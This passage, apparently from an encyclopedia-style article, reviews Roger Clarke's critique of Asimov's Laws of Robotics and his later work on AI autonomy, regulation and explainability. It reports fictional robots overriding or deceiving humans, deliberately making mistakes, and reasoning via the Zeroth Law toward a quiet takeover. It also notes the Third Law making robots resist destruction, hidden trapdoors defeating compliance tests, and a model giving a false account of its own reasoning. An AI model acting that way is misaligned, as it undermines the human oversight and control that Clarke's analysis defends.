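In the story, one of the altered robots hides among dozens that look just like it, and the staff have to devise tests to find it. Clarke concluded from this that rules are of little use unless someone can check that every machine contains them, unaltered and working. He added that real programs may contain deliberate trapdoors, and that nobody could devise an adequate compliance test for a complex system in a hostile environment such as war. Inspection would become harder still once robots designed other robots.

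### Autonomy and change

The First Law outranks the Second, so any robot can disobey people to protect them from harm. In "Reason", a robot keeps the human crew out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam more steadily than they can. In another story, the machines that run the world's economy deliberately make mistakes so that people will feel needed.

The last difficulty Clarke raised is that technology and values both change. Old robots will remain in use, and in his experience with software, altering an existing program is much harder than writing a new one. A later society might also care more about animals, which the Laws ignore, but find the old values scattered through its machines with no single rule to replace. He added that the Third Law would make robots resist being destroyed. This part of his argument is weak, because he had already explained that the Second Law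 seems to require a robot to let itself be dismantled when ordered.

### The Zeroth Law

Part 2 begins with the Zeroth Law, which Asimov added in the 1985 novel *Robots and Empire*. It forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. It is numbered zero because it ranks above the First Law. Asimov wanted to close an obvious gap, since a robot that strictly obeyed the First Law would protect one person even if this doomed everyone else.

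The Zeroth Law makes judgment much harder. A robot can see that a person is injured, but one of Asimov's characters asks whether anyone can point to an injury to humanity. Another observes that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, and the Zeroth Law with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke thought this overstated the certainty of the First Law, but agreed that harm to whole populations is far harder to predict.

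It also invites paternalism. A robot must prevent harm to humanity, relying on its own estimate of that harm, even when this means disobeying human orders or sacrificing the safety of individuals. A robot that trusts its own forecasts can therefore justify deceiving or injuring anyone who stands in its way. In the novels, a telepathic robot steers people's behaviour and may erase their memory of its powers for their own protection. The robots later decide that choosing between people is not enough and that "we must be able to shape" them. Clarke also noted that robots formulated the new Law themselves and came to count robots as human, so they could take over without using force. He did not think this was inevitable, but he saw it as a warning that one attractive addition to the Laws could change a great deal.

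### The extended Laws

Clarke next asked what other rules Asimov's robots must have been following, since the published Laws do not fully explain their behaviour. He arrived at a longer set, in which higher-ranked laws override lower ones.

| Law | What it requires | Why Clarke included it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Law | A robot may act only if the Laws govern its actions | Asimov wrote that a robot would stop working before it could break the First Law, so something inside it must check for violations |
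| Zero | Do not harm humanity or let it come to harm | The First Law protects only individuals |
| One | Do not harm a human being or let one come to harm | Asimov's First Law, now below Law Zero |
| Two | Obey humans, and after them superior robots | Some robots supervise others, and a human would otherwise have to order each subordinate to obey |
| Three | Protect superior robots, and after them oneself | A subordinate may have to sacrifice itself for the robot that directs it |
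| Four | Perform the duties one was programmed for | Giving constant instructions would be slow and tiresome |
| Procreation Law | Take no part in making a robot that the Laws do not govern | Robots will design and build other robots |

Clarke did not offer this as a solution. He suspected that the Meta-Law might create a logical problem, because it requires a system to judge whether its own rules apply. He also worried about the robot hierarchy, because democracies try to ensure that no one holds ultimate authority, while a simple chain of command gives it to whoever is at the top.

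Even the full set of laws would not prevent every killing. In one of Asimov's plots, a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve it, and neither robot knows it is taking part in a poisoning. More laws would not give the robots this knowledge, and Clarke expected each addition to create further conflicts.

### Clarke's conclusion and his advice

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories disprove the idea Asimov started from, that a set of rules can reliably control robots. Clarke expected a real attempt to write such laws to become a political process and to produce generalities too vague to program.

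Clarke therefore suggested using the Laws to guide the people who design and run systems. The Laws protect everyone equally and give a robot's owner no special status, whereas ordinary computer systems serve the organisation that pays for them. Even users, he wrote, had gained influence mainly because consulting them improved the return on investment. He wanted professional bodies to recognise the interests of other people affected by a system, and thought large projects might have to wait for public discussion of an independent impact statement.

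He also advised designers to leave some decisions to people. A decision is "structured" if a known procedure can settle it using well-defined data. He argued that automating less structured decisions invites mistakes. Trained people can recognise when the usual approach does not fit, and most people would rather suffer from the error of an "understandably incompetent human" than from a mysterious machine's. The argument that people are more competent has lost some of its force as machines have improved, but the preference for human judgment does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes. Clarke also wanted systems to keep users exercising their own expertise and to avoid presenting results with more authority than they deserve.

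Clarke noted that the manufacturers in Asimov's fiction lease out their robots and remain their owners, which makes it fairly easy to say who is liable. Real law had many gaps, so he wanted legislators to assign responsibility in advance and give everyone involved a reason to take care. He called for controls on robots and a second layer of controls to audit the first. He also asked professional societies to revise their codes of ethics, although he had written in 1988 that such codes were "seldom enforced, or even remembered".

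### How strong is the argument?

Fiction is weak evidence about engineering. Asimov's plots needed robots that went wrong in interesting ways, and he was pleased that the Laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep producing them. The stories therefore cannot show how often such rules would fail, or whether a competent engineer would have prevented the failures.

Asimov's stories can show that a failure is possible, which is enough to refute a claim that the Laws guarantee safety. Most of the difficulties also arise outside the fiction. "Harm" is ambiguous in ordinary life, and Clarke had already described the problems of testing and maintaining expert systems that businesses used.

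But his conclusion is too broad. Since the 1960s, engineers have been able to build robots with "guarded motion", in which onboard software blocks any move that would cause a collision or exceed a speed limit. Such a rule works because sensors can measure what it refers to. Clarke's argument is strong against general rules that a machine must interpret, but it does not show that narrow rules fail.

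In 2009 Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University proposed replacing Asimov's Laws altogether. They objected that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, although the law treats a robot as a product and looks for a person or company to blame. Their alternatives are:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot, as a working system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
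2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided that control can pass smoothly to others and the first two laws are respected.

Like Clarke, Murphy and Woods place the main burden on people, but they make this principle their first law. Their second law deals with his example of the disabled guard by allowing a robot to ignore an intruder's order, but it gives up the equality that Clarke admired in Asimov's version. Their third law addresses his worry that people may be unable to regain control, though they accept that a human should not always have the final say, such as when an aircraft must react faster than its pilot can. Words such as "highest" and "suit" are as vague as anything in Asimov. In the first law, at least, people must interpret them, and courts and professional bodies have long experience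 of doing so.

Ranked rules have since reappeared in codes for AI models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Asimov's robots could refuse an order if they thought obeying it would harm someone, but the draft does not let models refuse shutdown on those grounds. Microsoft would still have to define human control and check that its models comply. When the article appeared, it had not yet used the draft in training.

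### Reception

The articles first appeared in a magazine for computing professionals and later also drew readers interested in machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions. UNSW lists the 2011 reprint as one 31-page chapter and the 2020 reprint as two chapters near the front of the book. Murphy and Woods wrote that people had generally neglected the question of whether robots could perceive and reason well enough to follow Asimov's Laws, and they cited both articles as notable exceptions.

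At the end of 2025, Clarke counted more than 400 citations of the work in Google Scholar. The ANU research portal lists 78 Scopus citations for his second article.

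## Later writing on robots and artificial intelligence

Clarke has never worked in AI, but his consulting and research have often required him to assess AI tools. He writes that he put more effort into the field from the mid-2010s because its threats were growing.

Before then he had written about people who combine their bodies with machines. He spoke on the subject at the Ars Electronica symposium in Linz in 2005 and published an article on "cyborg rights" in 2011. He distinguishes devices that replace a lost ability, such as a pacemaker, from devices that add a new one, such as an implant that detects infrared light. From 2014 to 2016 he published five articles on drones, mainly about public safety, privacy and regulation. He wrote one of them with the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses. By mid-2025 the drone articles had more than 900 citations in Google Scholar, while his papers on human-machine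 hybrids had fewer than 100.

### The threats Clarke identified in 2019

In 2019, as he cut back his consulting, Clarke wrote three articles on AI for one issue of *Computer Law & Security Review*. In *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence* (Clarke, 2019), he argued that machines acting more or less independently make errors that people may be unable to explain, investigate or correct. He gave five causes, beginning with the autonomy that people grant to machines, which he divided into seven degrees.

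| Degree | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Acts |
| 2 | Analyses the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Advises on the options | Chooses |
| 4 | Recommends an action | Approves or rejects it |
| 5 | Announces what it is about to do | Can veto it |
| 6 | Acts and reports | Can interrupt or cancel |
| 7 | Acts | Nothing |

Clarke placed the boundary between machines with and without autonomy between degrees 4 and 5. In his view, a machine that cannot proceed until a person accepts its recommendation has no autonomy. He accepted degree 7 for fast, low-level tasks such as keeping an aircraft level, where a person might react too slowly. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 Max in early 2019, he expected authorities to insist that pilots can always take back control of a passenger aircraft. This boundary between degrees 4 and 5 is less clear in practice, because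 a person who approves every recommendation without reading it controls very little. Clarke conceded in 2023 that a machine might unduly influence a decision that a human formally makes.

Two other causes are careless assumptions about the data and about the method used to draw conclusions from it. For example, "good", "better" and "best" are only ranks. Software that codes them as 1, 2 and 3 and averages them treats the gaps between them as equal, which nobody has shown them to be. The fourth cause is that some methods are opaque, and the last is that nobody takes responsibility. An AI product passes from researchers to engineers, developers, sellers and users, and each can blame another. Clarke wanted the law to impose duties on all of them.

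### Fifty principles and how Clarke used them

In the second article, *Principles and Business Processes for Responsible AI* (2019), Clarke asked what an organisation should do about these threats. He expected little from business ethics, because no authority can settle which norms apply and company directors must put the company's interests first. He preferred risk assessment, which organisations already practise, but wanted them to repeat it from the viewpoint of each group a system affects. These groups include "usees", people affected by a system they do not use, such as tenants listed in a shared database. The method extends the privacy impact assessments he had promoted since the 1990s.

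To show assessors what to look for, Clarke collected 30 existing sets of principles, 22 of them about AI and 8 about the ethics of information technology more broadly. He merged their contents into 50 principles under 10 themes. They tell organisations, for example, to:

- consider less harmful ways of reaching the same goal;
- have a person review a decision before anyone acts on it;
- give the people affected an explanation they can understand;
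- avoid making a service conditional on accepting AI.

On average, the 30 documents covered only 10 of the 50 principles, even though Clarke gave credit for partial or weak wording. Only 11 of the documents called for an impact assessment. Documents from companies and from industry and professional bodies averaged 13%, about half the average for those from governments, academics and campaign groups.

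Clarke then used the list to score official guidelines. The OECD's AI principles of May 2019 covered 20 of the 50 principles (40%), while the European Commission's earlier *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* covered 37 (74%). Clarke found nothing in the OECD text that matched his principles on human control of AI or on consulting the people affected. He gave it credit for human review, but noted that it provided only for the "capacity" for human decisions, and only as far as the technology allowed. The OECD updated its principles in May 2024, so the score applies only to the original version.

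These percentages make most documents look worse than they are. Clarke built the list by combining 30 documents, so a short document with sensible priorities was bound to omit much of it. The Commission's guidelines, which scored highest, were among the 30 and so contributed to the list they were measured against, whereas the OECD's principles were not. The list is more useful for finding what a document leaves out than for ranking documents.

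### The case for co-regulation

Clarke began the third article, *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (2019), by asking whether AI needs regulation at all. High costs, competitors or bad publicity can restrain a technology without a new law. The Boeing crashes, which killed more than 300 people, led to the grounding of the aircraft. Clarke thought such pressures too weak for AI because much of it works out of public view. He also applied the precautionary principle, which holds that if people suspect an action is harmful and scientists do not agree that it is safe, those who want to take it must bear the burden of proof.

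He then compared the ways a society could regulate. Engineers can build limits into a machine, as they built governors into steam engines, and for robots this might mean something like Asimov's Laws. Clarke rejected that option, citing his own articles of 1993–94, and added that there is no way to encode human values in machines. Developers have since had some success training language models to follow written values, which counts against such an absolute claim, though it doesn't settle whose values a machine should follow.

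He had no more faith in self-regulation, since industry codes are rarely strict and hardly anyone enforces them. Ordinary legislation can be strict, but he considered it slow to change and open to lobbying. He therefore recommended co-regulation, in which parliament would pass a law setting out general principles, penalties and a regulator's powers. Industry, the regulator and representatives of the people affected would then negotiate a detailed, binding code, and the authorities could impose one if the talks failed.

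Clarke admitted that successful examples of co-regulation are hard to find. Australia has enforceable codes for broadcasting, telecommunications and banking, but he thought they offered only "a veneer of regulation". His plan also requires a parliament to pass the law that makes co-regulation work, yet he wrote that parliaments had minimal chances of discussing AI coherently.

### Complementary artefact intelligence

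Clarke came to believe that AI's problems began with the field's original aim, proposed in 1955, of making machines simulate human intelligence. In 2023 he argued that the world already had 8 billion human intelligences and would gain very little from machines that think like people. In 2019 he had raised a different problem with superhuman intelligence, which was that people may be unable to define reliably what would count as superior to their own.

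He proposed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "complementary artefact intelligence". An "artefact" is simply something people have made, and the word avoids the suggestion of a second-rate copy. In his 2019 definition, such intelligence:

1. is good at tasks that people perform badly or are unable to perform;
2. works within systems that include both humans and artefacts;
3. interacts effectively, efficiently and adaptably with both.

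Clarke calls the combination of human and complementary intelligence "augmented intelligence". One of his examples is a system that helped radiologists, without replacing them, to assess how severe pneumonia was in COVID-19 patients. He extends the idea to physical action, where a person with a tool can do more than either could alone.

Under this proposal, Clarke still accepts automation for dull, dirty or dangerous work and for tasks that machines demonstrably do better than people. A vehicle on Mars, for instance, has to steer itself because signals from Earth take about 20 minutes to reach it. He wants people to make the decisions that involve uncertainty, ambiguity or a conflict between the values of different groups. If an AI system cannot give reasons, he would keep it out of such decisions, limit it to analysing options, or surround it with safeguards and sceptical users.

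Clarke left room for academic research on human-like intelligence, but denied that it had any use in real-world problems. In 2023 he wrote that many practitioners had already abandoned it as a goal. In *How to Avoid a 'Robot Apocalypse'* (Clarke, 2025), an opinion piece he revised in January 2026, he changed "many" to "most". This is a poor description of the leading laboratories, though it may be true of people who build systems for reading number plates. In its 2018 charter OpenAI made artificial general intelligence central to its mission and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind also openly pursues general intelligence. Both companies sell products, so Clarke's exception for academic research does not cover them.

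His argument from population is also weak, because a large population can still have too few people with a particular skill or be unable to solve a particular problem. In autumn 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that human experts had long failed to solve, so abilities that only people once had can be useful in a machine.

Clarke's texts contain a reply. His definition includes things that humans "cannot do at all", and one of his 50 principles allows machines to replace people where the machines are demonstrably more capable, provided that the result still complements human abilities. Mathematicians can also check a proof without knowing how a machine found it, which removes much of his objection to opaque methods. But this reply weakens the proposal, because as machines improve, more work meets the test of "demonstrably more capable" and the definition rules out less.

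Clarke's 2023 forecast of another hard "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse, had also not come true by December 2026. He still saw signs of a bubble when he revised the opinion piece in January 2026.

### Why the generation of software matters

Clarke's objection to opaque AI rests on a history of programming that he first set out in 1991. In the opinion piece he distinguishes six generations of software tools. In the first two, programmers wrote in machine code and then in assembler, a more convenient shorthand for it. The third consists of languages such as Fortran and COBOL, in which a programmer spells out a procedure for solving a problem. Fourth-generation tools generate much of a program from templates. In the fifth, which includes rule-based expert systems, developers describe a subject area and the software applies the description to each case. In the sixth, which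 includes neural networks, developers supply large amounts of data and the software finds patterns in it.

If a bank rejects a loan application using a third-generation program, it can say that the applicant's disposable income was too low for the repayments. An expert system may be able to identify the rule that disqualified the applicant, such as one about age, but may not show that the income was also too low. With a neural network, Clarke writes, the bank can say only that the network's numerical weights at the time led to a refusal. The applicant cannot challenge that explanation, and a court cannot judge whether the refusal was fair.

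Clarke's example of software that a court could examine is Robodebt, the welfare-debt scheme based on averaged incomes. Its developers used a third-generation tool, so investigators could expose the faulty logic, although a test case took years to reach a senior court. The comparison is a little too favourable to old software, because the fault in Robodebt was a simple policy that critics could describe without reading any code. Clarke also doesn't discuss what a court can learn by testing a neural network from outside, for instance by changing one detail of an application and checking whether the result changes. Such a test can reveal discrimination, but it does not give the applicant a reason for the decision.

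Researchers in "explainable AI" try to supply reasons. Clarke calls their field "aspirational" and says it has made little or no progress. That assessment was too strong even in 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside a language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model internally represented Texas before it answered "Austin". They then replaced that representation with one of California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step helped to produce the answer.

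The same research also gives Clarke some support. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also found that a model's account of its own reasoning can be false. When they asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools, but it had actually combined a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit.

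Clarke (2025) anticipated part of this debate in *Principles for the Responsible Application of Generative AI*, where he complained that researchers were reducing explanation to "interpretability", a weaker goal. His claim about the lack of scientific progress does not hold, but his legal objection does, because someone refused a loan needs a reason for that decision in terms they can dispute, and a partial map of a network's internal steps may not provide one.

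### Generative AI and European law

Clarke's 2025 article applies his principles to systems that generate text. He lists 20 features that could cause harm, in four groups: the texts a developer collects, the system's limited grasp of language, its lack of any connection to the real world, and the way it produces answers. For example, machine-written text can enter the collections used to build later systems and repeat old errors. He also doubts that removing offensive material is always an improvement. If developers delete misogynistic writing, he argues, misogynists can more easily claim that reports of misogyny are exaggerated.

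The article keeps the 10 themes from 2019 and suggests how to recast the 50 principles for generative AI. Clarke wants users to treat such a system as an aid to their own decisions, since fluent answers can lull even trained professionals into trusting it. His claim that these systems only associate words by sequence and proximity is weaker. The Texas experiment suggests that a model can also represent a fact and use it to reach another, although this does not show that the model understands either fact as a person would.

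In the same article Clarke scored the European Union's AI Act at about 30% against his principles. He complained that the Commission had essentially ignored its own experts' 2019 guidelines in developing the law. But the score counts only the topics a document covers, not its legal force. The Act is binding and carries penalties, while the guidelines were voluntary, so the Act could protect people better on the matters it covers.

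In a working paper of September 2025, Clarke considered the broader question of whether the arrangements under the Act could deliver what Europe and the rest of the world need. He summarises his answer as "A resounding 'NO!'". For this evaluation he consolidated his earlier work into a general framework for designing and judging regulatory regimes, which *Computer Law & Security Review* was due to publish. In his 2019 article he had already grouped criteria for judging regulation under its process, product and outcomes, giving particular weight to openness, the interests of everyone affected, and enforcement.

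In *Complementary GenAI*, a March 2026 post to a mailing list, Clarke (2026) described a better experience with the search tool Perplexity. He had asked it about Samuel Burton, an early figure in computing at Australia's statistics bureau. Perplexity reported finding no clear match and suggested where else to look. It missed an official honours record and a newspaper obituary, but Clarke was impressed that it "didn't make anything up". He concluded that complementary generative AI "does exist". He based this mainly on one query, with a few later trials in which Google's Gemini also did well and Microsoft's Copilot did badly. He judged the tools by how they behaved and did not ask whether they could explain their inner workings.

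### Clarke's view of catastrophic risk

Clarke fears serious harm from AI but dismisses predictions that machines will destroy humanity. In 2023 he wrote that many people had reacted in a "paranoid manner" to fictional images such as a robot apocalypse. He traced such fears to Samuel Butler's 1872 writing on self-replicating machines and E. M. Forster's 1909 story of people who depend on a machine they no longer understand. He wanted researchers to start from real experience and project it carefully into plausible futures. In the opening lines of the 2026 version of his opinion piece, he likewise sets aside "the more fanciful prophecies of doom".

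The dangers he takes seriously are closer to those in his privacy work. Organisations make decisions they cannot justify, people have nobody to appeal to, and power moves to the companies that control the machines. He warns that technologies will "run out of control" unless people change how they think about AI, but he means that people will gradually hand over decisions to machines and the organisations behind them. In 2023 he called for moratoria on dangerous techniques until adequate regulation is in place.

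Clarke gives no detailed argument against the catastrophic scenarios. Their origin in fiction does not make them false, and he had used Asimov's stories to find real problems in engineering. His dismissal is also hard to reconcile with the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to take a suspected risk. He could answer that the principle applies only to scientifically plausible harm, a condition in the stronger legal version he quotes. He would then have to show that the loss of human control is not scientifically plausible, and he does not attempt this in either the 2023 article or the opinion piece.
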